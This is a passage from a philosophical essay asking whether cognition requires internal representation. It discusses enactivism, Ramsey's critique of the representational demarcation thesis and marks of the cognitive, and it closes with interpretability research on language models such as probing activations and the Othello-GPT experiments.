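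This may still be action without representation. Aguado and López-Moliner lean towards the view that the assumption about gravity need not be an inner representation, and they point out that participants could pick up the simulated gravity from what they saw. That explains the 81 per cent better than the 19 per cent, which the display could not have supplied. The participants kept something from life on Earth where it no longer applied, which looks like an inaccurate representation of gravity. But a pendulum clock would run slow on the Moon, and nobody would say that it misrepresented the Moon's gravity.

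The acceleration rule doesn't settle the matter either. To follow it, a fielder's nervous system must contain some state that varies with the acceleration of the ball's image and guides the legs. Such a state is much simpler than a model of the trajectory, but it raises the same dispute as the governor's arms over whether it represents anything. The rule also leaves part of the task unexplained, because Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) found in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that people do not use optical acceleration cancelling to judge whether they can catch a ball at all.

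### An agent that tells circles from diamonds

Representations are easier to look for in a simulated agent, because the investigator knows every variable. In 2003 Randall Beer analysed an agent that moves left and right along the bottom of a two-dimensional world while circles and diamonds fall towards it. The agent has seven distance sensors and a network of fourteen simulated neurons. Beer found a network that would catch circles and avoid diamonds by using an evolutionary search, which keeps the best networks in each generation and varies them.

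The successful agent centred itself under the falling object, moved from side to side, and then stayed or moved away. Beer explained this with equations for the network, the body and the object together. He also swapped one shape for the other during the fall. After an early swap the agent treated the object as the new shape, and after a late one it carried on as if nothing had changed. The network did not classify the object at any single moment and then pass the result to the motors.

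Telling shapes apart is at least something psychologists study, so this agent is a better example than the governor. But if a late swap makes no difference, some state of the agent must preserve the effect of the earlier shape. That state may be spread over several neurons and the agent's position, and look nothing like a symbol for "circle". As we saw with Adams and Aizawa's condition, however, a representation doesn't have to be a separate symbol. Beer's equations explain the behaviour without mentioning representations, but the agent could still have them.

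### Why covariation is not content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin offer a more general argument that would apply to the arms, the fielder and the agent. In *Radicalizing enactivism* (2013) they defend radical enactivism, the view that basic minds work through a creature's interaction with its surroundings and have no content. Hutto and colleagues use "content" to mean something that can be correct or incorrect.

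The argument starts from the fact that scientists can easily find states that covary, such as the number of rings in a tree trunk and the age of the tree. If a tree fails to grow a ring in a bad year, a forester who counts the rings may get its age wrong, but the tree has made no mistake. Covariation can hold or fail, but neither makes anything true or false. Anyone who thinks that basic minds have content must therefore explain, in scientifically respectable terms, what must be added to covariation to produce content. Hutto and Myin call this the hard problem of content and think that nobody has solved it. Salis (2022), in *The given and the hard problem of content*, sums up the central point by saying that covariance relations do not constitute content.

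The usual proposal is to add a function that comes from natural selection, as Millikan does. A frog's visual system evolved to make the frog snap at flies, so when the frog snaps at a pellet, perhaps it has misrepresented the pellet as food. Hutto and Myin accept that selection can explain what a creature's response is aimed at. But they say this shows only that the frog's response failed, as a heart can fail, not that the frog was in a false state.

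They make this claim about only some kinds of thought. As Raleigh explains in *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, they hold that people who use language have thoughts that can be true or false, such as the belief that the museum is on 53rd Street. Such thoughts depend on public symbols and on a community that teaches its members to use them correctly. Radical enactivism is therefore a theory of perception, skilled action and some kinds of memory and imagination.

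This concession is a problem because people who set up a convention seem to need thoughts about the symbols and about one another, so it is hard to see how creatures without any content could have started one. Raleigh notes that Hutto and Myin give few details of how social practice produces content. He also argues that, if it does, we have no reason to forbid talk of content inside the head. The numerals on a pocket calculator have meaning only because people use them for arithmetic, but it is still very useful to say that one part of the calculator carries the one and another stores the last result.

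The blog post *Radicalizing Enactivism?* makes a different complaint, that Hutto and Myin's contentless "signs" are mostly a new way of describing what cognitive scientists already call representations. This seems fair where the two descriptions predict the same behaviour. Failure to solve the hard problem also doesn't alone show that basic minds have no content, just as failure to explain heredity in chemical terms in 1850 didn't show that children inherited nothing from their parents.

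### The magnetic bacterium

Hutto and Myin still need to explain how a creature without content can be directed at anything. Certain marine bacteria, which Dretske discussed in 1986, make this easier to understand. They contain small magnetic crystals that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down towards the north, so northern bacteria that swim along it go deeper, away from surface water whose oxygen would harm them. If someone moves them to the southern hemisphere, or holds a bar magnet in the wrong place, they swim up towards the oxygen instead.

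The bacteria's swimming is directed at water with little oxygen, in the sense that it evolved because it took them there. But it is not clear that anything in the cell represents that water. The magnetic field turns the cell as it turns a compass needle, and it turns dead cells too. When a magnet leads a bacterium upwards, we can say that its swimming has failed to do what it evolved to do without saying that the bacterium misrepresented where the oxygen was. Philosophers who follow Millikan would disagree, because they take the crystals to represent whatever direction the cell needs to go in. But the magnetic force already explains the turning, so treating the crystals as representations adds little to the explanation.

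Schlicht (2018), in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, proposes a distinction that fits the bacterium. Whole organisms are directed at things, while mental states and their mechanisms do the representing. A simple creature can be directed at what exists around it without representing it, but being directed at something that does not exist requires the right kind of inner mechanism. Schlicht leaves open whether directedness without representation is cognitive. The example of the bacterium doesn't settle this, because people who doubt that bacteria think will say it shows only how much a creature can do without thinking.

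*E. coli* is a harder case for an enactivist, because methylation of its receptors lets past conditions affect how it swims now.

### The absent and the abstract

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio's 1994 reply to van Gelder, Beer and others centred on problems they called representation-hungry. They accepted that some behaviour needs no representations, but thought their opponents' examples were too easy because the thing the agent dealt with was always there to guide it. A problem is representation-hungry if it concerns something absent, such as tomorrow's breakfast, or something abstract, meaning a category whose members share no feature by which the senses could identify them. The Pope's belongings are abstract in this way because his ring and his robe have no visible feature in common that marks them as his.

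One of their examples involves macaques. A monkey that grooms a high-ranking female tends to get her support in fights, so other monkeys do well to avoid fighting it, and they often do, long after they saw the grooming. They can't see any sign of the grooming at the time of a possible fight, so it seems that something inside them must carry information about it.

Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, deny that a thing's absence makes representation necessary. They imagine a woman who walks around a sideboard every day to cross her hallway. One day somebody removes the sideboard, and she walks the same curve in the dark without noticing that it is gone. If her walking involved no representation of the sideboard before, its removal cannot have created one.

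Degenaar and Myin say the same about imagination. If seeing something is a skilled way of exploring it with the eyes, then imagining it may be a partial repetition of that exploring. There is some evidence for this. People who imagine an object tend to make the eye movements they would make if they were looking at it, and random eye movements disrupt the image. The usual theories of imagery also treat it as continuous with perception, though they hold that both involve representations. So Degenaar and Myin conclude that we have to decide first whether perception is representational, and that the absence of the imagined object doesn't help us decide.

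On abstract properties, they reply that different causes can have the same effect without the effect representing them. A hand, a puff of air and a magnet can all move a piece of iron, but its movement doesn't represent any of them.

Both replies refute the claim that absence or abstractness is enough to prove representation. But the woman in the hallway behaves as if the sideboard were still there, whereas the macaques' behaviour depends on what they saw. Two monkeys may face the same opponent in the same clearing, and only the one that saw the grooming will back away. The lasting difference between them need not be a representation, since an injury from an old fight could also make a monkey back away. Calling the difference a representation is more natural if the monkey can combine it with other things it has learned, such as the female's loss of rank. Degenaar and Myin allow that a state's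 wider role might make it representational, and say only that this would be a different argument.

Romo's experiments provide some evidence of this sort. His monkeys felt the two vibrations one after the other, so they had to compare the second with one that had stopped. In 1999 Romo and colleagues reported that certain neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, kept firing during the gap, at rates that rose or fell with the frequency of the first vibration. The brain therefore has a state that varies with something absent, and the task requires such a state. A radical enactivist can still describe this state as covariation without content, but it does what Clark and Toribio thought only a stand-in could do.

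In the more recent *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, Facchin reads Clark and Toribio as making an empirical challenge rather than claiming that representations are strictly necessary. He thinks the challenge wrongly assumes that when something is absent or abstract, the surroundings generally don't supply the missing information. For example, a traveller who has never been to Milan can get from the airport to the cathedral, which is 60 kilometres away and out of sight, by following signs, reading maps and asking people.

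People do rely on their surroundings this way far more than theories of inner maps suggest. But signs and maps are also representations, and somebody has to understand them. Benedetta must also keep heading for the cathedral when she passes signs to other places. Facchin answers that he is only removing an argument for representations, so he doesn't have to explain how she does these things. His position is consistent, but it doesn't provide the explanation Clark and Toribio asked for. The appeal to signs also doesn't apply to macaques, which have no signs to follow.

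### Would coupling make thermostats cognitive?

A thermostat and its room affect each other, as do Watt's governor and its engine. If such coupling is enough for cognition, the thermostat and the governor are both cognitive, a conclusion few people want to accept.

Defenders could add requirements, such as learning or a living body that maintains itself. These might well exclude the thermostat, but then the added requirements, rather than coupling, would distinguish cognition from other processes. Coupling also leaves out too much. A person who lies still with closed eyes and multiplies 17 by 6 is thinking, and no loop of sensing and moving seems to guide the calculation. So coupling by itself seems neither sufficient nor necessary for cognition, however well it explains how people catch balls.

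Hutto and colleagues agree that without content there is no obvious scientific way to say what makes something cognitive. They conclude that we should stop assuming that basic minds are inside the head, but a critic can equally conclude that we should keep content.

Requiring representation for cognition doesn't necessarily exclude thermostats either. The bend of a thermostat's metal strip varies with the temperature and controls the heating, so on Bechtel's broad conception it represents the temperature. Excluding thermostats requires a stricter conception, but the stricter it is, the more likely it is that some perception and skilled action will fail to meet it.

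### Some cognition or all of it?

Raleigh accepts that psychologists don't always have to explain things by inner representations, but he rejects the stronger claim that the idea of content inside the head is a confusion. The evidence supports him. Beer's agent and the fielder show that we can usefully explain some perception and action without mentioning representations. Whether such cases contain any representation depends on the conception we use. On the strict conception, which requires a state that can stand in for something absent, some cognition quite likely has none, although the gravity experiment makes the fielder a less secure example than he was in 2009.

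There is much less evidence that no cognition needs representation. Perhaps the most relevant work is by Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2002), who used a dynamical model to explain how people judge whether they could reach an object with a rod. The model accounts for how people's answers depend on the order in which they see the rods, without any inner picture of reaching. This shows that such theories can sometimes explain judgments about imagined actions. But the rod and the object were in front of the participants, so only the action was absent.

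Language-based thought is harder still to explain without representation, and Hutto and Myin grant that it has content. Some of their allies accept such content but deny that anything in the brain carries it. Degenaar and Myin suggest that people might learn to think by using public symbols and then exercise the same skill without symbols, either in front of them or in their heads. They admit they don't develop this suggestion. It would have to explain why someone who multiplies 17 by 6 in the dark usually gets 102, and why they get a different answer when the numbers are different.

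## Should representation be part of the definition of cognition?

Someone who multiplies 17 by 6 in the dark probably uses representations of numbers to do it. That is a claim about how people think, and experiments bear on it directly. The claim that nothing could count as cognition without representations goes further, because it is about what cognition is. As the philosopher Andrew Richmond notes, neuroscientists say that the brain supports navigation by representing features of space, and language by representing the meanings of words. One could accept every such explanation and still think that some cognition involves no representation.

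In 2017, William Ramsey used this distinction to argue against what he called the "representational demarcation thesis", the view that a process is cognitive only if it involves representations, and that a theory is about cognition only if it describes them. He had argued earlier that many things cognitive scientists call representations should not be called that, but he wanted this argument to persuade even people who think the brain is full of representations.

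The thesis that cognition requires representation has many supporters. José Luis Bermúdez wrote in 2010 that cognition without representations or computation is "almost a contradiction in terms", and Adams and Aizawa's demand for nonderived content is a stricter version of this view. The thesis appeals partly because psychologists broke with behaviourism by explaining behaviour through inner representations. Ramsey replies that they made such explanations acceptable but not compulsory. Some behaviourists, including Edward Tolman and Clark Hull, had already described states between stimulus and response that look much like representations.

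### Does the thesis hold back research?

Ramsey first objects that the thesis excludes theories before anyone has tested them. Scientific theories have often turned out far stranger than earlier researchers thought possible, so it is unwise to decide in advance what a theory of the mind must contain. He accepts that there are good scientific reasons to think some capacities involve representation, such as Noam Chomsky's arguments about language, but he knows of none for thinking that they all do. He suspects that the requirement comes from tradition and from how we ordinarily talk about beliefs, memories and dreams, which are all about something.

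A defender can reply that a definition doesn't stop anyone from doing research. Beer could have gone on studying his circle-catching agent whatever people called it. Ramsey himself thinks that little of scientific importance depends on the label "cognitive", and if he is right, withholding the label is unlikely to do much harm.

The label does have effects, though, because people act on it. Akagi notes that biologists study viruses even though many definitions of life exclude them, whereas people who deny that something is cognitive usually conclude that cognitive scientists should not study it. Ramsey points out that the thesis would exclude Beer and Linda Smith from cognitive science, although both worked in the field at Indiana University. Smith and Esther Thelen had explained, without appealing to representations, how infants learn to walk. This is a good reason not to base jobs or research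 grants on the thesis, but a weak reason to think it false, since even a true definition could do damage if people applied it too eagerly.

Ramsey's comparison with consciousness is more persuasive. Descartes and other early thinkers equated the mind with conscious thought, so unconscious mental processes would have made no sense to them. Most psychologists now accept such processes because they found that unconscious stages of memory and perception help explain what people remember and see. Psychologists still want to explain consciousness, but they no longer require it of everything they study. Ramsey thinks we should treat representation the same way.

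However, when psychologists stopped requiring consciousness, they could still point to something that conscious and unconscious processes shared. In the 1860s Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference, and an inference leads from some contents to others. The unconscious stages of vision seemed psychological largely because they resembled reasoning in this way. A process without content lacks this resemblance, so anyone who wants to call it cognitive must say what else it shares with reasoning or remembering.

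### Psychology without content

In *Debunking enactivism*, Matthen (2014) asked Hutto and Myin how cognition differs from wrestling if it is just interaction between a creature and its surroundings. Two wrestlers continually respond to each other, but gripping someone's arm is not the same as thinking about them. Someone can wrestle the tallest man in town without knowing that his opponent is the tallest. Matthen traces the problem to Aristotle, who asked how perceiving something differs from merely being affected by it, the way hair is warmed by the sun.

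Ramsey argues that we should define cognitive science by what it explains, as we do with other sciences. Geology is roughly the study of rocks, mountains and minerals, and a geological explanation doesn't have to mention any particular kind of thing. Cognitive science is the study of learning, perception, memory, reasoning, language and so on. On this view, a brain process that is crucial for storing memories is cognitive whether or not it involves representation, while one that only regulates the heartbeat is not, unless researchers later find a good reason to include it.

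On this view, psychology differs from physiology in its questions, and psychology's answers may or may not mention content. The proposal also helps Rupert, whose account of cognitive systems needed some prior idea of which behaviour is intelligent. The view implies that B. F. Skinner and other behaviourists were cognitive scientists, because they studied learning. Ramsey accepts this, and says that the so-called cognitive revolution changed how people investigated cognition, which they had been doing all along.

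Ramsey may seem to rely on the same everyday ideas he warned against. He replies that he uses them only to pick out what needs explaining, and that scientists can revise the list as they learn more. This is fair, but the items on the list need interpretation. Memory is on it, and immunologists also say that the immune system has a memory of past infections, so we need a reason not to count immune memory as cognitive. A natural answer is that a person remembers something, such as an address, while an immune cell is merely ready to respond, but this answer relies on the person's memory having content.

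Ramsey can allow some of this. He agrees that remembering, believing and imagining are representational activities. But he denies that every psychological capacity must be like them, or that we have to explain them by finding further representations inside the head. If we explain a mental image by an inner picture, for example, we still have to explain what makes the inner picture an image of anything. So content may help to identify some of what psychologists study without determining how they must explain it. But it doesn't explain why learning to walk counts as psychological when the heart's adaptation to exercise does not. Ramsey can say only that we already tend to think of the first as psychological and not the second. That is a reasonable way to start a science, but it doesn't explain what psychological capacities have in common.

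Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, offer a different reason to connect cognition with representation. They argue that an agent can't learn from its mistakes unless it can misrepresent things, and conclude that fallible rational agents must have mental representations. Their argument rests on what these agents have to do, so it doesn't depend on a definition of "cognition". A radical enactivist would object that a creature can adjust after a failure without having misrepresented anything. Even if Bielecka and Miłkowski are right, their conclusion covers only agents that learn from mistakes by correcting misrepresentations, and some perception and skilled movement may not require such learning.

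### A theory that cannot lose

According to the representational theory of mind, we think using internal representations. Most of its supporters regard it as an empirical theory, which experiments could in principle refute. Ramsey's second objection is that these supporters cannot also make representation part of the definition of cognition.

If representation is part of the definition of cognition, no finding could count against the theory that cognition requires representation. Suppose researchers established beyond doubt that outfielders catch balls without representing anything. According to the representational demarcation thesis, this would show only that catching a ball is not cognitive, and the same would be true of every other apparent counterexample. The definition would also exclude any rival theory that explains cognition without representation, because such a theory would not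 count as a theory of cognition.

The best reply is that a definition can begin as a discovery. Chemists discovered that every atom of gold has 79 protons, and they can now use this fact to exclude fool's gold. Using it this way doesn't make the discovery any less empirical. Akagi observes that several proponents of a mark of the cognitive, including Adams and Aizawa, present their proposals as empirical hypotheses. Representation may likewise turn out to be what makes a process cognitive.

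This reply shows that the thesis could be both empirical and true. But chemists found the same structure in all the many samples that everyone accepted as gold. Cognitive scientists also agree on some clear cases of cognition, including perception, the control of movement, memory and reasoning. Yet some of the most successful explanations that don't appeal to representation are explanations of perception and movement. Until researchers find representations there too, the thesis is at best a prediction about where cognitive science will end up, and we cannot yet use it to decide which theories are about cognition.

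### How little does it take to represent?

Ramsey's third objection is that the thesis has made the idea of representation almost empty. If a model has to contain representations to count as a model of cognition, its builders will be tempted to find some. Ramsey thinks this happened with artificial neural networks. In many of these models, simple units pass activation to one another along connections of different strengths. The units and connections are crucial to the result, but Ramsey sees nothing in passing on activation that deserves to be called representing. He suspects that people call the units representations partly so that the networks will count as cognitive. Murat Aydede, for example, wrote that if the units do not represent, it is hard to see how networks could be models of cognitive phenomena.

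If every internal state that responds to an input and affects what happens next is a representation, then the representational theory of mind is only the claim that what goes on inside us affects what we do. Almost everyone would accept that, including most enactivists.

It doesn't follow that we should drop the requirement, because a defender of the thesis could insist on a stricter standard for representations. Similarly, shopkeepers have a reason to call ordinary eggs organic, and the usual remedy is to enforce a standard for organic eggs.

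Matthen suggests an account on which content depends on how a whole system uses its states. Suppose Sally believes P, and also believes that if P is true, Q is true. We expect her to believe Q too, but we would have no reason to expect this if her beliefs only covaried with the facts. On this account, her beliefs have content because they interact in ways that suit the information they carry. Matthen thinks the same is true of parts of the visual system. An area that recognises faces responds to circles and lines only when they are in the right arrangement.

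Matthen's comparison of a sea hare with a dog shows that representation can involve much more than a causal link. Experimenters can condition the sea hare, a marine animal with about 20,000 neurons, to withdraw its gill in new circumstances, but this changes only one response. A dog that has learned to expect food at five o'clock may sit by its bowl, whine, pester its owner and salivate if no food arrives. One piece of learning controls all these responses, so it is more plausible that something in the dog stands for the time of its meal. Matthen also says that the sea hare stores a representation of a regularity in its surroundings, but is less sure that this is a separate state of the kind the dog seems to have.

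Other philosophers set even more demanding conditions. Paweł Gładziejewski has defended a view on which a representation must share a structure with what it represents, as a map does, and must guide action. It must also be usable when the thing it represents is absent, and the system must be able to detect when the representation is wrong. Few causal intermediaries would meet all four conditions.

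A strict standard for representation answers the charge of emptiness, but it also makes the thesis exclude more from cognition. Some psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and hold that the fast kind handles much of our pattern recognition and everyday association. Ramsey notes that some fast processes may work without retrieving any stored information. On a strict standard, they might contain no representations, and the thesis would then exclude them from cognition even though these psychologists regard them as thinking. Defenders could avoid this by loosening the standard, but then they could not answer Ramsey's complaint.

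### Is the dispute about anything?

This difficulty suggests that there may be no correct standard. In *Arguing about representation*, Rowlands (2017) concluded that whether cognition requires representations is probably a spurious question. He allowed that there may be a fact about whether a given thing is a representation, but held that establishing whether cognition requires representations would have no practical or theoretical use. This conclusion is striking because his own mark of the cognitive includes the production of a representational state, although he offered that mark as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one.

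According to Hutto and Myin's *Much ado about nothing?* (2018), Rowlands thinks any choice of the properties that make something a mental representation is arbitrary. The case of Watt's governor supports his view. Van Gelder and Bechtel agreed about how the governor's arms move. They probably disagreed about whether the arms represent anything only because they had different conceptions of representation, so more measurements of the governor would not resolve their disagreement.

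Hutto and Myin concede that the question is pointless as it stands, but think it is worth asking once we say what we mean by "representation". They use what they regard as the standard notion in cognitive science, on which a mental state presents a thing in a particular way, so that someone can believe the morning star is a planet without believing the evening star is, although both are Venus. Hutto and Myin propose that theories without such states can explain just as much with fewer theoretical commitments, and say that accepting this would greatly change the sciences of the mind. Gallagher (2015), in *Re-presenting representations*, goes further, arguing that the word "representation" is at best a placeholder for an explanation that someone still has to give.

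Hutto and Myin are right that more specific questions have answers. For example, we learn something about how a monkey compares two vibrations from Romo's finding that some neurons keep firing between them, whether or not we call the firing a representation. But replacing the general question with specific ones creates a problem for anyone who wants to define cognition by representation. Being usable in the absence of its object and presenting its object in a particular way are different properties, and each would give a different boundary for cognition. A defender of the definition would have to explain why one of those boundaries is the right one.

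### Can cognitive science do without a mark?

Ramsey suspects that apart from "turf wars and funding issues", little depends on separating the cognitive from the noncognitive. Akagi thinks that public money is reason enough to care. Akagi's other reasons are that students and the public find it hard to understand why a science of cognition studies emotion and movement, and that philosophers need to know what they are assuming when they appeal to that science.

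One option is to give up the search for necessary conditions. Cameron Buckner treats cognition as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together, none of which is required. Akagi likens this to a field guide, which lets a birdwatcher identify a species from enough of its usual features even if one is missing. Buckner expects scientists eventually to find a kind of mechanism that explains why the properties occur together. Akagi is alarmed that, on this account, an animal's learning to avoid a taste that made it ill does not count as cognitive, although psychologists study such learning.

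Facchin objects that any cluster definition leaves borderline cases, and that Buckner's proposal was meant only to separate cognition from association in a limited range of cases. Borderline cases are a serious problem only if cognition has a sharp boundary. Facchin himself is tempted by the idea that cognition is vague, and if it is, a definition that left no borderline cases would be wrong.

Akagi proposes to describe the disagreement among experts instead of settling it. He illustrates the method with a toy definition, on which an action is brave if it is admirable and dangerous to the person doing it. Two people may agree that skydiving is dangerous but disagree about whether it is admirable, and therefore about whether it is brave. They have the same concept of bravery but apply one part of it differently.

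In *Cognition as the sensitive management of an agent's behavior*, Akagi (2021) applies this method to cognition. On his analysis, a process is cognitive if it is part of a mechanism that belongs to an agent, is sensitive to the agent's circumstances and manages the agent's behaviour. Scientists can interpret three of these terms more or less strictly.

| Term | Strictest reading | Loosest reading |
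|---|---|---|
| Belongs to an agent | Is an attached part of a living body | Reliably serves the goals of anything that has goals |
| Sensitive to circumstances | Represents some of them, with nonderived content | Transforms information about them |
| Behaviour | Visible bodily movement at roughly the speed of animals | Also includes the directed movement of microbes |

Every reading of the analysis counts recognising a face as cognitive and excludes a rock warming in the sun. Otto's notebook qualifies if a mechanism can belong to Otto by reliably serving his goals and if conventional content is enough. The magnetic bacteria qualify only on loose readings. The analysis shows that people who argue about microbes and plants may disagree about what behaviour is, a question that Akagi thinks philosophers have neglected in favour of representation. It reasonably treats representation as one way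 of being sensitive to circumstances, a way that some scientists require and others don't. It shows which assumptions lead to which answer about whether Otto's notebook is part of his thinking, but not which answer is right.

Facchin explains why it is so hard to do better at present. An everyday concept of cognition probably wouldn't supply a strict definition, since according to most psychological theories of concepts, we classify things by typical features or overall similarity. A scientific definition would have to come from cognitive science, but its rival traditions have contradictory ideas of cognition. We would have to choose among these traditions before we could find the mark that was supposed to help us choose.

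New evidence may not break this circle, because the traditions disagree about which findings are relevant. Arguments have not ended such disputes either. In 1969, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a powerful critique of early neural networks, but other researchers went on developing them. Calling a process cognitive whenever researchers in any of the traditions do would not help, since everyone could carry on as before. Facchin claims only that nobody can define cognition at present, and that the traditions might one day converge.

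Niccolo Aimone Pisano's 2024 doctoral thesis, also called *The Mark of the Cognitive*, is a little more hopeful. It considers requiring a first-person perspective for cognition, but rejects this along with the whole approach of starting from human minds. It recommends starting from what living things in general do. The most promising theory of this kind is based on the free-energy principle, which says roughly that organisms act so that what they sense is consistent with their continued existence. But in *An instrumentalist take on the models of the Free-Energy Principle*, Aimone Pisano argues that we should treat the models used with this principle as useful tools, not literal descriptions. The models might therefore improve our understanding of cognition without helping us identify which systems have it. The exchange over *E. coli* fits this conclusion, since both sides used the free-energy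 principle and still disagreed about whether the bacterium is cognitive.

### Why machines make a criterion harder to avoid

Ramsey's advice to start from familiar capacities works best where nobody doubts that there is a mind. When psychologists study how Inga remembers an address, they already know that she remembers it, so whatever in her brain explains her remembering is cognitive. When a language model gives the same address, people disagree about whether it is remembering anything.

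If we judged the machine only by what it does, even a pocket calculator would have a cognitive capacity, since most people count arithmetic as one. If we also required it to work in the right way, we would again face the functionalist's problem of how much detail about its workings matters.

Everyday judgement gives little guidance about machines. Facchin cites a 2005 survey in which 44 per cent of Swiss respondents considered robots genuinely intelligent and 56 per cent did not, and a 2017 study in which Italian and Japanese high-school students differed in the mental properties they attributed to androids. Specialists are divided too. Facchin says that researchers who study microbes and plants tend to favour undemanding definitions of cognition that suit those organisms, whereas those in robotics and AI tend to favour demanding ones because they know that extremely simple devices can deal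 skilfully with their surroundings.

Akagi's analysis raises a different difficulty, because all three of his readings of "behaviour" involve some kind of movement. A robot such as Herbert moves, and a person who answers a question moves their mouth or hands. A language model has no body to move, so none of its processes would be cognitive on any of these readings. It would be grouped with the warming rock, which everyone agrees is not cognitive, even though people disagree sharply about language models. Akagi offers his readings only as examples, and it would be easy to add one that includes writing text, but we would be adding it because of a view about machines that we already held.

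Buckner's cluster may also be less reliable for machines. In animals, several signs of cognition may be good evidence of the others because the same kind of mechanism produces them all. A machine that works differently could have only some of the signs.

Representation is a more promising criterion here, because investigators can look for it without first deciding whether the machine's answers count as thinking. But a language model is similar to the networks Ramsey complained about, though much larger. If any internal state that affects the output is a representation, every running model has representations, and we learn nothing by finding them. A standard like Matthen's would require states that the model uses in many different ways, each of which fits the information they carry. If investigators found such states, we would have some of the same reason to believe that the model thinks as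 we have to believe that the dog expects its dinner. Failing to find them would be weaker evidence that the model does not think, since some human cognition may not involve them either.

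## Do language models have internal representations?

Researchers have to infer what a dog expects mostly from its behaviour. With a language model, they can record every number in the network as it runs, change some of them, and run it again on the same input. But the numbers are unlabelled, so researchers need experiments to find out whether any of them stand for anything.

### Reading and changing activations

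A language model keeps a separate list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). Every layer of the network updates these lists, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. In "The cat sat on the", the list for "sat" at first reflects only that word, but later layers can add that it was a cat that sat. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) use this example in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* to explain activations, the numbers in these lists, which they consider the most likely place to find representations. Activations change with every input, unlike the network's weights, which are numbers set during training.

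A probe is a second, much smaller network that learns to predict some fact from the activations alone. For example, to test whether a translation program registers the language of its input, researchers can train a probe on the program's activations for many English and French sentences, correcting its predictions, and then test it on new sentences. If the probe predicts the language of the new sentences well, the activations carry information about the language.

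The translation program may still be unable to use that information, since a powerful probe might be computing the answer itself. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to a scavenger hunt. You may get stuck on clues that a clever friend can follow, but surely you can follow any that a child can. Researchers therefore prefer very simple probes.

To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers intervene on the activations. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". Researchers can find the part of the activations that marks "these" as plural, change it to singular, and see whether "apple" becomes more likely. If the activations are a list of a thousand numbers, they pick out a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Many features seem to correspond to directions in that space, so adding another list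 of numbers to the activations can be enough to change a feature.

### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman proposes that an internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if it meets four conditions:

1. Information: R carries information about z.
2. Exploitability: S can use that information.
3. Behaviour: using it enables S to behave robustly in ways related to z, so that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour.
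4. Role: R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Information here means mutual information, which has an exact definition:

I(z, R) = H(z) − H(z | R)

H(z), the entropy of z, is the average uncertainty about z, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know R. Suppose z is a fact with two equally likely answers, such as whether a coin landed heads. H(z) is then 1 bit. If R indicates the wrong answer 1.7 per cent of the time, whichever answer is correct, the remaining uncertainty is:

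H(z | R) = −0.017 log₂ 0.017 − 0.983 log₂ 0.983 ≈ 0.12 bit

So R carries about 0.88 bits. It would carry about 0.53 bits if it were wrong 10 per cent of the time, and none if it were wrong half the time.

The first condition requires only that the figure be above zero, which is easy to meet because almost everything correlates with something. The other three are meant to answer Ramsey's complaint that researchers call any link between input and output a representation. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available at the factory that printed it. When a traveller steers by the map, their behaviour depends on the streets but not on the ink, so the map represents only the streets. Someone who used the map just to soak up spilled milk would not be using it as a representation. Similarly, a unit in a network might pass on activation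 and happen to correlate with French without representing French. It represents French only if changing it changes how the network deals with French, in a way that fits what the unit supposedly represents.

These conditions exclude many causal links, but a thermostat's metal strip seems to meet all four, since it keeps the room's temperature steady despite draughts and sunshine. Yetman proposes that meeting all four is enough for something to be a representation, so thermostats would have representations, as they do on Bechtel's broad conception. Anyone who thinks this is too generous will want a stricter test.

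Jacqueline Harding's account is similar to Yetman's but has a stricter requirement, that a representation must be able to be wrong. Yetman leaves this out because, he argues, errors in a representation don't by themselves explain failure. A driver who keeps to the highways will do well even if the map is wrong about everything else, while holding a perfect map upside down will lead to mistakes. This is a good reason not to equate accuracy with success, but it doesn't show that something could be a representation without being either accurate or inaccurate.

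Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, hold that we can't tell a representation from a mere causal link unless misrepresentation is possible. They also describe how to look for misrepresentation once we have a theory of what a state is supposed to represent. Suppose a model follows a singular subject with a plural verb. Researchers can check whether a probe reads the subject as plural from the model's activations. If it does, they can change the activations to represent a singular subject and leave everything else alone. If the model then produces the right verb, its mistake probably came from an internal state that misrepresented the subject as plural.

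### Othello-GPT

A language model might do without internal representations by working like a look-up table, which pairs each input with a stored output. A multiplication table that stops at 12 times 12 has no answer for 13 times 12, but someone who can multiply can work it out. So one way to tell whether a model is just a look-up table is to test it on cases it can't have stored.

Researchers have done this most thoroughly with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal can therefore depend on many of the earlier moves.

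In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on millions of Othello games written as lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3". They did not give it the rules or show it a board. When it had to continue a game, 99.99 per cent of its moves were legal. They also trained a version without any games that began with one particular move of the four possible opening moves. On games with all four openings, 99.98 per cent of this version's moves were legal, which a table of stored games could not have achieved.

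They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or blank, and the probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. (The figure of 0.88 bit doesn't apply directly, because each square has three possible states and they are not equally likely.) Next, they changed the activations as if a disc had changed colour. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no sequence of legal moves could have produced that board.

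Only fairly complex probes had worked, so the probes might have been computing the board themselves. Neel Nanda and colleagues settled this later in 2023 by training probes to classify the discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Very simple probes could then read the board, and adding a single direction to the activations was enough to flip a disc. This coding suits the task because the model has to predict both players' moves and the same rules apply to each. The researchers had at first looked for a human description of the board that the model didn't use.

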